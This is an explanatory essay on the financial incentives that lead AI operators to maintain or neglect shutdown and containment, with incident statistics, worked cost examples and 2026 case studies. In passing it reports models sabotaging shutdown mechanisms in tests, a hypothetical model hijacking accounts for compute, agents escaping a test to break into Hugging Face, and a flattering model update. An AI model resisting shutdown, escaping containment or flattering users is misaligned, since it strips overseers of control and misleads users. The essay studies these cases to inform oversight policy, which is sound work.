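# Giving the operators of AI systems a financial reason to keep shutdown and containment working

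## What does it take to stop or contain an AI system, and who can do it?

Shutdown incentives are the financial and legal arrangements that determine who gains and who loses when a company stops a dangerous AI system. They include how companies pay their managers, the fines and damages that regulators and courts can impose, insurance, and the rules on who may stop or restart a system. These incentives matter because a company that stops a system immediately loses sales and customers, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. An operator (any company that runs an AI system, whether or not it built the system) can therefore have a working off switch and still have good commercial reasons not to use it.

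### From slowing a system down to shutting it off

Operators can choose from a range of safety interventions, meaning steps that stop or limit a running AI system, depending on how serious the danger looks. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) contains an early list of these interventions for developers that control access to their models. The list does not help with models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

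The mildest step is to slow the system down. A developer can cap how many requests a customer sends per hour or how long a person uses the product. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, set a time limit in October 2025 after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children. Fortune (2025) reported that users under 18 were limited to two hours of open-ended chat a day at first, and less over the following weeks.

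An operator can also restrict some of a model's capabilities and leave the rest available. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026 with automatic filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Axios reported that OpenAI chose to limit access to the strongest hacking tools of its model Astra, which had found two previously unknown software flaws in testing and chained them together (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

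Suspending some users restricts them more than limiting their use does, without affecting anyone else. Character.AI first limited how long under-18s could chat, and said it would end their open-ended chats by 25 November 2025, while adults kept theirs.

An operator can undo a fault introduced by an update by restoring the earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found within days that the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Restoring the old version took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. This decision was an override, which means releasing a system or keeping it running despite a safeguard or an objection.

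Containment means letting a system run only within limits on its network access, tools, permissions or users, and isolation is a strong form of it. In August 2026, OpenAI isolated its unreleased model Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability, the top level on OpenAI's own scale, as the company explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI moved Astra into closed test environments with restricted network and tool access and paused internal work that did not meet the new security rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*. It continued developing the model within those limits.

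Shutdown, the most severe step, ends a system's operation for all users and tasks. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez (2026), describes the best-known recent case. On 12 June 2026, three days after the public release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from that model and from its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everybody. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. Operators that lack milder steps, such as blocking only some users, will find every stop expensive because they have to shut the whole system down.

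The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill before the US Congress, lists similar graduated measures. It would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring large operators to be able to throttle a model, disable a capability, suspend the system, shut it down, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to weigh the risk that such a measure disrupts critical infrastructure.

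O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to pull their models once those models were built into many other products. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days, before other businesses had built much on either.

### Three conditions, and why willingness matters most

An intervention is available only when it works technically, when someone has the authority to use it, and when that person is willing to.

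Operators may lack the technical means to stop an AI system. ISACA (2026), an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 professionals and found that 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% thought they could do it within an hour. ISACA later added that only 12% reported a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI that their organisation tests regularly. Unlike other machines, a capable AI system may also work around attempts to stop it. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. These tests were contrived, and Perez classes only two cases in the record of real incidents as resistance.

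Even when a shutdown mechanism works, the people on duty may lack the authority to use it. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that hijacks its customers' accounts to get more computing power. By the time the security team understands what is happening, it is five in the morning and the chief executive is asleep. A written plan lets the team's leader shut the model down without asking anyone. If the company had no such plan, the model would have kept running until someone senior was awake to approve the shutdown.

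Stopping a system also takes someone willing to do it. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past a marked, working stop button that any of them could have pressed without losing money. He died ten days later. Perez uses the case to show that even the simplest stop can fail because nobody uses it, and adds an example from aviation. A clear rule requires pilots to break off an unstable approach to the runway and go around again, but they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

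Financial incentives first affect an operator's willingness to stop a system, and through it the other two conditions. An operator that does not want to stop its system has little reason to test the off switch or to let a night-shift engineer use it. O'Brien and colleagues predicted that companies that fear lost income, a damaged reputation and less careful rivals may build too little capacity to stop their systems, or set too high a threshold for using it. ISACA's 12% fits that prediction, though inexperience would also explain it.

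### Who holds the controls

For example, a travel company might run a booking agent on a cloud provider's servers. The agent is a program that uses a developer's AI model to search for flights and pay for them. Each of the three firms can stop only part of this system.

The developer can keep the model from answering, but instructions the model has already issued may still go through. The travel company, which is the business customer here, can cut the agent's access to the payment account, though the program may retry or find another route. The cloud provider can shut down the server, but someone can then start the program again elsewhere. Perez counts six points where the system can be halted, down to the processors and the power supply, and stresses that halting it at any of them does not recall a message already sent or reverse a payment already made.

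Inside each firm, individuals decide whether to stop, restrict or restart a system. A decision-maker is anyone whose consent or action the firm needs to do so, such as the product manager who owns the service or the engineer on call. Many firms have not settled who these people are. When ISACA asked who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28% of respondents named the board or executives, 18% the head of technology and 13% the head of security, while 20% did not know.

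Sometimes someone other than the operator stops or contains an AI system. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

For sorting out such cases Perez proposes four questions about any stop:

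- What can people halt, at which point, how fast, and with what side effects?
- Who may halt it, under what conditions and against whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify the halt?
- Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, and the reason for pressing it is plain to everyone. In the Fable 5 case, it was clear that Anthropic could stop the model by cutting off access. But the company and the government disagreed about who should have the power to stop a model, what proof was required, and above all who should have the final say on the model's safety. The law settles little of this so far. Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or to be able to stop it.

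The list has no separate question about willingness to stop a system, but Perez observes that whoever profits from a running system may have no incentive to interrupt it.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez also tried to measure how often harmful AI gets stopped, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified 1,400 incidents from the reports without access to the other's answers. The classifications covered whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and what could have stopped it. Perez settled disagreements by personal review and by rules fixed before the final count. Excluding the 187 incidents in which AI was not central to the harm left 1,213.

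In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. For example, a security robot ran into a small child in a California shopping mall, and the case counted as "no stop" even though the mall withdrew its robots within days. Among the 241 stops, the most common kind was a private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product (76 cases). Government agencies accounted for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, were the least common, with 32.

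Perez found that stopping the system was possible, at least in principle, in all 972 incidents. In 340 of them, somebody had the means to stop the system but did not use them. In the other 632, something needed to stop the system was missing, and what was missing depended on the harm.

| Type of harm | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
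| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

Autonomy made a similar difference. Authority was what was missing in 87% of these cases when the system was an ordinary tool, but in 14% when it was an agent pursuing a goal over many steps with little supervision. The 14% figure is based on 35 cases.

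The two language models that coded the incidents agreed on whether AI was central in 91% of them, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on what could have stopped it in 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five, so both models can make the same mistake. The finding that most systems went unstopped still holds among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, where the share is 83%.

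The split between law and technology is less certain. A coding rule assigned deepfakes and similar AI-made content to the "authority" column, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases there. Someone who thought the main obstacle was the lack of reliable screening tools could move all 331 to the technology column, and the overall share of cases missing authority would drop from 80% to 28%.

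The most telling disagreement for incentives is over operators that could have switched their systems off but had no legal duty to. In 273 of the 972 cases, the two models split over whether the operator failed to use a stop or the law failed to supply one. Either way, the operator could have stopped the system and did not, which may well be because it was unwilling. The 340 is therefore a poor count of unwilling operators, and some of the 506 probably belong with them. The 80% figure is also not the rate at which companies ignore danger, because a catalogue of harms seldom includes stops that prevented harm.

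### Whose loss counts

An operator might hesitate to shut down an AI system because it would pay for only part of the harm the system could cause. Suppose an AI agent that handles payments earns its operator $1 million a day, and engineers need one day to check a possible fault. If the agent runs during that day, there is a 10% chance that it destroys $30 million of other people's money, an expected harm of $3 million. The operator would have to repay only $5 million of the $30 million, so its own expected loss is $0.5 million, less than the $1 million it would earn by keeping the agent running.

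Leaving aside the inconvenience to customers, shutting down the agent costs the operator $1 million and prevents $3 million in expected harm, so the agent should be shut down. But the operator would bear only $500,000 of that harm, so it keeps the agent running. The other $2.5 million is an externality, a cost that falls on people who did not make the decision.

If the operator buys insurance that covers its $5 million, running the agent for another day costs it nothing in expectation, and it has less reason to look for faults. This is moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else bears the loss.

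Making the operator pay for all the harm, without insurance, would give the company a financial reason to stop the agent, since a stop would lose it $1 million in sales but save it $3 million in expected harm. The manager on duty might still have a financial reason to leave the agent on. Suppose a day's lost sales would cost this manager a $20,000 bonus for certain, and an accident, which has a probability of 10%, would cost a $50,000 bonus, or $5,000 on average. The manager is then better off leaving the agent on, although the company wants it off. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, and it can also make managers too cautious. A manager who would lose a career over any accident, and nothing over a needless stop, might switch the agent off for a risk of one in a thousand, giving up $1 million of the company's sales to avoid an expected harm of $30,000.

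## Why would an operator leave a dangerous system running?

An operator that thinks only about money will stop a dangerous system when the stop costs it less than the harm it would otherwise pay for. The payments agent involved one day and a few million dollars. A company that sells a model to millions of people faces the same choice with larger sums, and a regulator may also fine it for running on. The operator gains by stopping if

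*income lost < (chance of harm × harm × share of the harm the operator bears) + expected penalties*

The income is what the operator would have earned over the whole stop. The chance of harm is how much the stop lowers that chance, so if stopping removes half of the danger, only half of the chance counts. The operator's share is everything an accident would cost the company, including damages, lost customers and sales lost while a regulator keeps the system off. Expected penalties are the fines for failing to stop, multiplied by the chance that anyone imposes them.

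Society's losses include all of the harm, no matter who suffers it, but not the penalties, because those only move money from the company to the state.

### The $570 million gap

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose engineers find signs that attackers could use a model to shut down banks' payment systems, and they need 14 days to fix the fault. Taking the model off sale for that time costs the operator $55 million a day, or $770 million. If the model stays on sale, there is a 2% chance of an attack that does $100 billion of harm, of which the operator would bear 10%. No law penalises the operator for keeping the model on sale.

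| | Operator | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Harm counted | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected harm avoided (2%) | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Income lost in 14 days | $770 million | $770 million |
| Result of stopping | loses $570 million | gains $1.23 billion |

The operator therefore keeps the system running. To make shutting it down equally attractive, lawmakers would have to raise the operator's share of the harm from 10% to 38.5% ($770 million of the $2 billion) or threaten it with expected penalties of $570 million. Proposed daily fines are meant to provide that threat. A fine charged only after an attack would have to be $28.5 billion, because the operator would expect only a one-in-fifty chance of paying it.

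The same gap raises the level of risk at which the operator would benefit from stopping. With these sums, society is better off stopping the model once the chance of an attack passes 0.77%, but the operator is better off stopping only above 7.7%. If engineers reported a risk of 3%, the company would have a good commercial reason to ignore them, even though the risk was high enough to justify stopping. Because nobody can measure such a chance precisely, the company would also have a reason to prefer the lowest estimate available.

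The operator's lost income is only a rough measure of what society loses when an AI system is stopped. If customers switch to a rival for two weeks, the operator loses that income but society loses little. Customers who have no substitute, such as a hospital that has built the model into its scheduling, may lose far more than they paid the operator.

Anthropic told investors in October that its third-quarter revenue had reached $16.8 billion, as Dina reported in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn* (2026). The company's amended share-sale filing raised that slightly, to $16.956 billion. The original figure is about $183 million a day. An operator of that size that lost $55 million a day would lose about 30% of its sales. It would probably save little on costs, because suppliers of computing power usually expect payment whether or not the customer's models are running. Anthropic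 had committed to purchases and leases worth $895.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

If that operator could only shut off everything it sells, 14 days would cost it about $2.56 billion, which is more than the $2 billion of expected harm. By this rough measure, even society would be better off leaving the system on. Suppose instead that the danger comes from a quarter of the customers who use the faulty model, and the operator can cut off only them. The cost of stopping then falls from $770 million to $192.5 million. That is just under the $200 million the operator itself expects to lose from an attack, so it would stop even without a legal requirement.

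Quick diagnosis also makes a stop cheaper. Suppose the 2% is the chance that the fault exists at all, and one day of tests with the model switched off would show whether it does. The operator loses $55 million that day and, if the fault is real, another $715 million while engineers fix it. The average cost is $69 million, low enough that the operator gains by stopping to check.

### Keeping a control in working order

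Maintaining an off switch and using it are separate decisions. The operator pays for upkeep every year but benefits only in a year when it needs the switch and chooses to use it. An operator that already knows it would keep the system running despite a warning therefore gets nothing for the money it spends on maintenance and drills.

Suppose upkeep and testing cost $10 million a year, and each year there is a 5% chance of a warning like the one about the payment systems. A working switch is then worth 5% of $1.23 billion, or $61.5 million a year, to society. It is worth nothing to the operator that bears 10% of the harm, or even to one that bears 38.5%, which only breaks even when it stops. An operator gains from paying for upkeep only if its share of the harm exceeds 48.5%. At that share, each use of the switch leaves the operator $200 million better off, and one expected use in twenty years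 makes that an average of $10 million a year, which equals the cost of upkeep.

A fine or liability rule just strong enough to make an operator use a shutdown mechanism is therefore too weak to make the operator maintain it. This supports requiring maintenance directly. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent at each point where someone can halt it.

Operators routinely use many of these controls. They restore earlier versions after faulty updates and block customers who break the rules, so they keep those tools working. They are more likely to neglect controls needed only for stopping the system, which is rare and expensive.

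OpenAI's monitoring of its own research is a partial example. Before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It later concluded from tests that the safeguards then on its commercial products would have prevented the break-in. It had not applied them to this experiment, partly because researchers had deliberately lowered the safeguards to measure what the models could do.

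OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest released model at the time. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it watches, which Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, thought might eventually raise OpenAI's prices. After the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work. This is the quick diagnosis that makes stopping affordable, and OpenAI extended it across its research only after the break-in. That accident may have raised the company's estimate of the danger, or of how much the company itself would suffer. Its engineers may also not have foreseen such an escape.

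### June 2026: the government stops Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three decisions from 2026 show the calculation in practice. Only the first took a product off the market, and the operator made that decision unwillingly. Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The Commerce Department's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic decided to cut off everyone because it had no way to single them out. Fable 5 returned worldwide 19 days later, on 1 July.

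Anthropic has not published a figure for the sales it lost, but they were probably a small part of its total sales. In May the company was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day, so 19 days without any sales would have cost it about $2.4 billion. But its other models stayed on sale throughout, and customers could switch to them. Many subscribers were also not yet paying extra for Fable 5, because their plans included it through 22 June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*.

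The order may have hurt Anthropic more by reducing investors' confidence than by reducing sales. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated how the ban had changed the prospects for Anthropic's stock-market listing, then did so again after the government lifted the ban. Its pessimistic forecast of Anthropic's value rose from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, which it judged to have reversed half to three-quarters of the ban's damage to that forecast. Its middle forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. These figures come from one forecaster's model, but the $93 billion increase is far larger than any plausible loss of sales in June.

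Obeying the order would have cost Anthropic less if it had been able to sort its users by nationality, because it could have kept serving Americans. If Americans had accounted for half of the two models' sales, the loss would have been half as large. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that establish a user's nationality. Before June, an AI company had little commercial reason to build them.

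The June case also shows a limit of any scheme that makes operators pay for harm. Anthropic stopped because the law required it to, but it thought the danger was negligible. It had reviewed the bypass that worried the government and found that it revealed a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could find without a bypass. It knew of no resulting harm. The chance of additional harm in the calculation was therefore close to zero, so Anthropic would have had no financial reason to stop even if it had to pay for all the harm.

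An operator with a lot to lose also has a motive to find the danger negligible, and outsiders cannot tell from a public statement whether that motive affected its judgement. A penalty for ignoring an order avoids this problem because it gives even a company that thinks the regulator is wrong a reason to comply. Its weakness is that the regulator may actually be wrong. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that in this case the government had followed no transparent legal process and given only verbal evidence.

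### August 2026: OpenAI holds back work on Astra

OpenAI slowed down voluntarily, in stages. Immediately after the break-in at Hugging Face, it suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. It introduced the stricter security rules for Astra on 7 August, the day after staff reached their conclusion about its hacking ability. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs continued under the new rules.

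OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it did not give a figure. It lost no current sales, because Astra was not yet on the market. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company still planned to release the model.

Delaying a product can be much cheaper than withdrawing one. Suppose a new model will bring in $55 million a day for a year, and its release slips by 14 days. If the year of sales simply starts two weeks later, the company loses only the use of the money for those two weeks. At an interest rate of 10% a year, this comes to about $77 million, a tenth of the $770 million it would lose by suspending sales of an existing model for 14 days. An operator that expected to bear $200 million of harm would accept the delay and refuse the withdrawal. The saving disappears if a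 rival brings out a better model in the meantime and permanently takes those two weeks of sales.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful that summer. Its agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Another escape, by a stronger model, would have badly damaged the company's reputation. The government had also just shown that it could force a new model off the market three days after release. Fortune (2026) suggested in June that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions of dollars. Both risks increase the operator's share of the harm, or its expected penalties, and so make a voluntary pause more attractive.

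The company gave safety as its reason for the pause, writing that its monitoring, alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and security had to stay ahead of the risks, and that it wanted to take the time needed to achieve this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). In December 2023, long before it had a model that dangerous, the company had published the scale on which Astra reached the top level, as a guide to what it would do at each level. A company that commits this early does not yet know how much a pause will cost.

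### November 2026: Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delay did not affect any product on sale, as Rojas pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). The company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

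Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision in an essay. He said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it), and that no specific incident had prompted it. The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to work such as security and alignment. That transfer may set the company back more than the six-week delay, since these people would otherwise have been making the next model more capable.

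Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the stock market opened after the company announced the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is weak evidence that stopping doesn't cost a company money, because it is a single opening price for a stock that had been trading for eleven days, and investors may have been reacting to the plan for regulating the whole industry in the same essay. Still, the rise makes it hard to argue that investors punish every pause. They had reacted differently to weak sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, noted that prediction markets lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value by about 4% after the third-quarter figures showed slower growth. Investors may mind a delayed training run much less than a loss of current income.

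The timing also reduced the cost of the delay. Anthropic had completed its share sale on 19 November, raising a record $81 billion, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A delay could no longer disrupt the sale, and the company had ample cash to operate in the meantime.

At the same time, Anthropic was under pressure from people whose good opinion it needs. Nolan wrote that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A company that recruits partly on its reputation for caution could lose staff if such criticism spread, which might harm it more than a six-week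 delay would.

### What the voluntary pauses show

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work on a major model without being ordered to, and Anthropic did so without an incident to prompt it. Some critics of the industry are therefore wrong to say that AI companies will never stop for safety's sake. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus in October that Anthropic would not slow its own development unless the rest of the industry did the same. A month later the company delayed its training run on its own, though only by six weeks.

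A narrower version of the criticism still holds. Both companies acted before release, when a pause mostly postpones income, and neither gave up a product that was already earning money. The one stop in 2026 that did remove such a product needed a government order, and the operator disputed the reasons for it. We would expect this pattern if companies follow the stopping calculation. But three well-publicised decisions by two companies cannot alone establish a pattern, and operators do sometimes withdraw things already on sale. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, though customers could still pay for the previous version, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18, though under pressure from lawsuits.

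The companies' stated motives also don't settle whether they acted from conscience or from interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit" and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described how caution can also benefit a company. He wrote that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices persuaded them to join. Once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in copying the practice, and customers sometimes have a similar effect. If this is right, a pause brings the operator some income or talent that partly offsets the cost of stopping, and the calculation should include this gain.

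This gain would help most with small and visible pauses. A reputation for caution might well be worth a six-week delay in training. It is less likely to be worth $770 million in lost sales, and it gives a company no reason to stop if the public would never hear of the stop, or of a warning that a manager ignored. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. An outsider would need the company's own estimates of what each choice would cost, written before it decided, to test that claim.

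## Should people who judge risk be paid in company shares?

A decision to stop an AI system often starts with a risk evaluator, an employee whose job is to judge whether a system is safe to build, release or keep running. AI companies pay most of their technical staff, including evaluators, partly in shares. If an evaluator's warning delays a release and the share price falls, the evaluator loses money.

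### How share pay works

An AI company usually promises a new employee a grant of shares on top of a salary. The shares vest in portions, often over four years, with each portion becoming the employee's own after a set period of work. Someone who resigns or loses the job gives up whatever has not vested. Many companies also make new employees wait for the first portion, and the standard wait is 12 months, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff that December that it would end it altogether. It wanted new employees to take risks without fear of losing their job before they received any shares. Giving an unwelcome warning is one such risk, although the company's main purpose was to attract staff.

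In 2025, OpenAI gave its roughly 4,000 employees share pay averaging $1.5 million each (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*).

Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so the company arranges occasional sales to investors. OpenAI completed at least eight in five years, which brought its employees more than $9 billion, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026). Anthropic held its first in May 2025 and was planning another in February 2026, at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Because these sales are infrequent, bad news just before one can cost employees a lot of money.

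A stock-market listing makes shares easier to sell, though not at once. Palazzolo wrote in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that Anthropic's listing in November 2026 was about to make many of its employees millionaires. But insiders could not yet sell billions of their shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The price opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $88.30 on the second, so those shares lost a fifth of their value while insiders were unable to sell them. Until such restrictions end, an evaluator who holds restricted shares has a personal interest in keeping the price up.

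### What a warning costs the person who gives it

Suppose an evaluator owns $3 million of shares in a company worth $1 trillion, which is roughly Anthropic's value in late November according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). In the earlier example of the bank payment systems, taking a model off sale for 14 days cost the operator $570 million. The evaluator owns three millionths of the company, so their part of that loss is about $1,700. Few people paid this much would keep quiet about a risk to avoid losing $1,700.

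A warning costs the evaluator far more if it changes what investors expect of the company. If it delays an important new model and the share price falls by 4%, the evaluator loses $120,000. If it persuades the company to give up building more powerful models and the price halves, the evaluator loses $1.5 million. So the more serious the warning, the more share pay discourages it. Share prices do not always fall, and Anthropic's rose after it announced its training delay in November, but an evaluator cannot count on that.

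Shares also give their owner a reason to prevent accidents. Suppose that, without the delay, there is a 2% chance of an accident that halves the share price. The evaluator's expected loss from the accident is $30,000, compared with $120,000 from the delay, so the evaluator does better financially by keeping quiet. Giving the warning makes financial sense only if the chance of the accident exceeds 8%. A colleague with ten times as many shares has ten times as much to lose either way, but the threshold is still 8%. Paying evaluators in shares gives them the financial interests of shareholders, who have little reason to count harm to outsiders.

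An evaluator paid in shares can lose more money by being dismissed than from a fall in the share price. Suppose Anthropic granted an evaluator $4 million of shares, vesting evenly over four years, when the company was worth $350 billion. At a valuation of $1 trillion, those shares would be worth about $11.4 million, ignoring dilution from new shares. If the company dismissed the evaluator after one year, the evaluator would lose the unvested shares, worth about $8.6 million. A new employer would probably offer a new grant, but at current prices, so it would not replace the gain. An evaluator who thinks a warning might lead to dismissal therefore has good reason to delay it until the next portion vests.

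### Paying evaluators in cash

In September 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, proposed that AI companies pay their risk evaluators in cash rather than shares. Scholl argued that almost everyone responsible for warning of danger at these companies stood to lose huge sums by doing so. Paying them in cash would remove this conflict of interest without waiting for any technical advance. Scholl thought that even if making AI safe turns out to be easy, people may survive only if companies get such basic things right.

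In the example, cash pay would remove both the $120,000 loss and the $8.6 million loss, although the company could still dismiss the evaluator. It would also remove the $30,000 incentive to prevent an accident. With no direct stake in the share price, the evaluator would need other reasons to care about accuracy, such as professional pride or a reputation for being right.

Companies pay in shares partly to save cash. In the debate on Scholl's proposal, one critic estimated that a mid-level engineer or researcher at a large AI company earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. Paying a thousand such people entirely in cash would take about $600 million more each year. But evaluators are a small part of the staff. Paying fifty of them entirely in cash would take an extra $30 million a year on those figures, or $75 million at OpenAI's average share pay for 2025. The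 larger sum is little more than 1% of what OpenAI spent on share pay that year. The company could also raise about the same amount by selling investors the shares it no longer gave to evaluators. The largest operators are not short of money either. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz.

Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. The people who run dangerous-capability tests clearly do, but a chief executive who reads the results and approves the release has more influence and usually more shares. One response to Scholl was that no technical or strategy employee should have a stake in profits, so that fewer of the people steering the company would have a reason to play down danger. That would cost OpenAI up to $6 billion a year in cash at its 2025 rates. Even if the ban covered only evaluators, a researcher who expected the share price to keep rising would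 see a move into evaluation as a pay cut, and some of the best candidates might refuse it.

Another suggestion was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then give them an enormous prize. Only people with other income could afford to take the job, and anyone short of money would be easy to influence. The prize would also be difficult to award, because if the company heeds a warning and fixes the fault, there may be no proof that an accident would have happened.

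"Windfall equity" is a gentler version of the same idea. Employees would receive shares that pay out only if the company, or the world, develops AI that safely makes life much better. If a catastrophe destroyed the company, these shares would make little difference, because ordinary shares would be worthless too. They would matter more if the company grew rich while other people were harmed, because ordinary shares would still pay out. Someone would have to judge whether AI had turned out well, possibly decades later, and staff would value such a distant and uncertain payment at a small fraction of its face value. If the payout also depended on the employee's own company winning, employees would still have a motive to race. Windfall equity might suit senior managers who are already rich, but it could not replace an evaluator's ordinary pay.

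### Does a financial stake bias honest judgement?

The calculations so far assume that evaluators who stay silent do so deliberately. But an evaluator might sincerely come to believe that a profitable model is safe. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) called this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They argued that professionals with a conflict of interest are often unaware of how far it has compromised them.

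Three experiments tested part of this idea. In the first, reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm judged five invented cases in which the accounting rules allowed no clear answer. Half read that they had been hired by the company whose accounts they were checking, and the other half by an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The first group's own valuations also leaned towards the company, but that difference was not statistically significant.

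An 8-point difference is modest, but real clients might have more influence. The auditors were only imagining the client and had nothing to gain by pleasing it. They also had reason to be on guard, because the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

The second experiment varied how agents were paid. It put 112 volunteers into groups of four, each made up of a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent advising each of them on the price. Some agents received a fixed $9. Others received $3 plus a bonus that rose as their client got a better price, and a third set received $3 plus up to $10 in future business if their client chose to give it. Each agent then gave the experimenters a private valuation and earned another $3 if it was within $3 million of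 the $14 million set by a panel of experts.

The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both groups had read the same documents and had a reason to be accurate, but their valuations still favored the side they had been working for. How the agents were paid made no significant difference. Even those on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, were biased.

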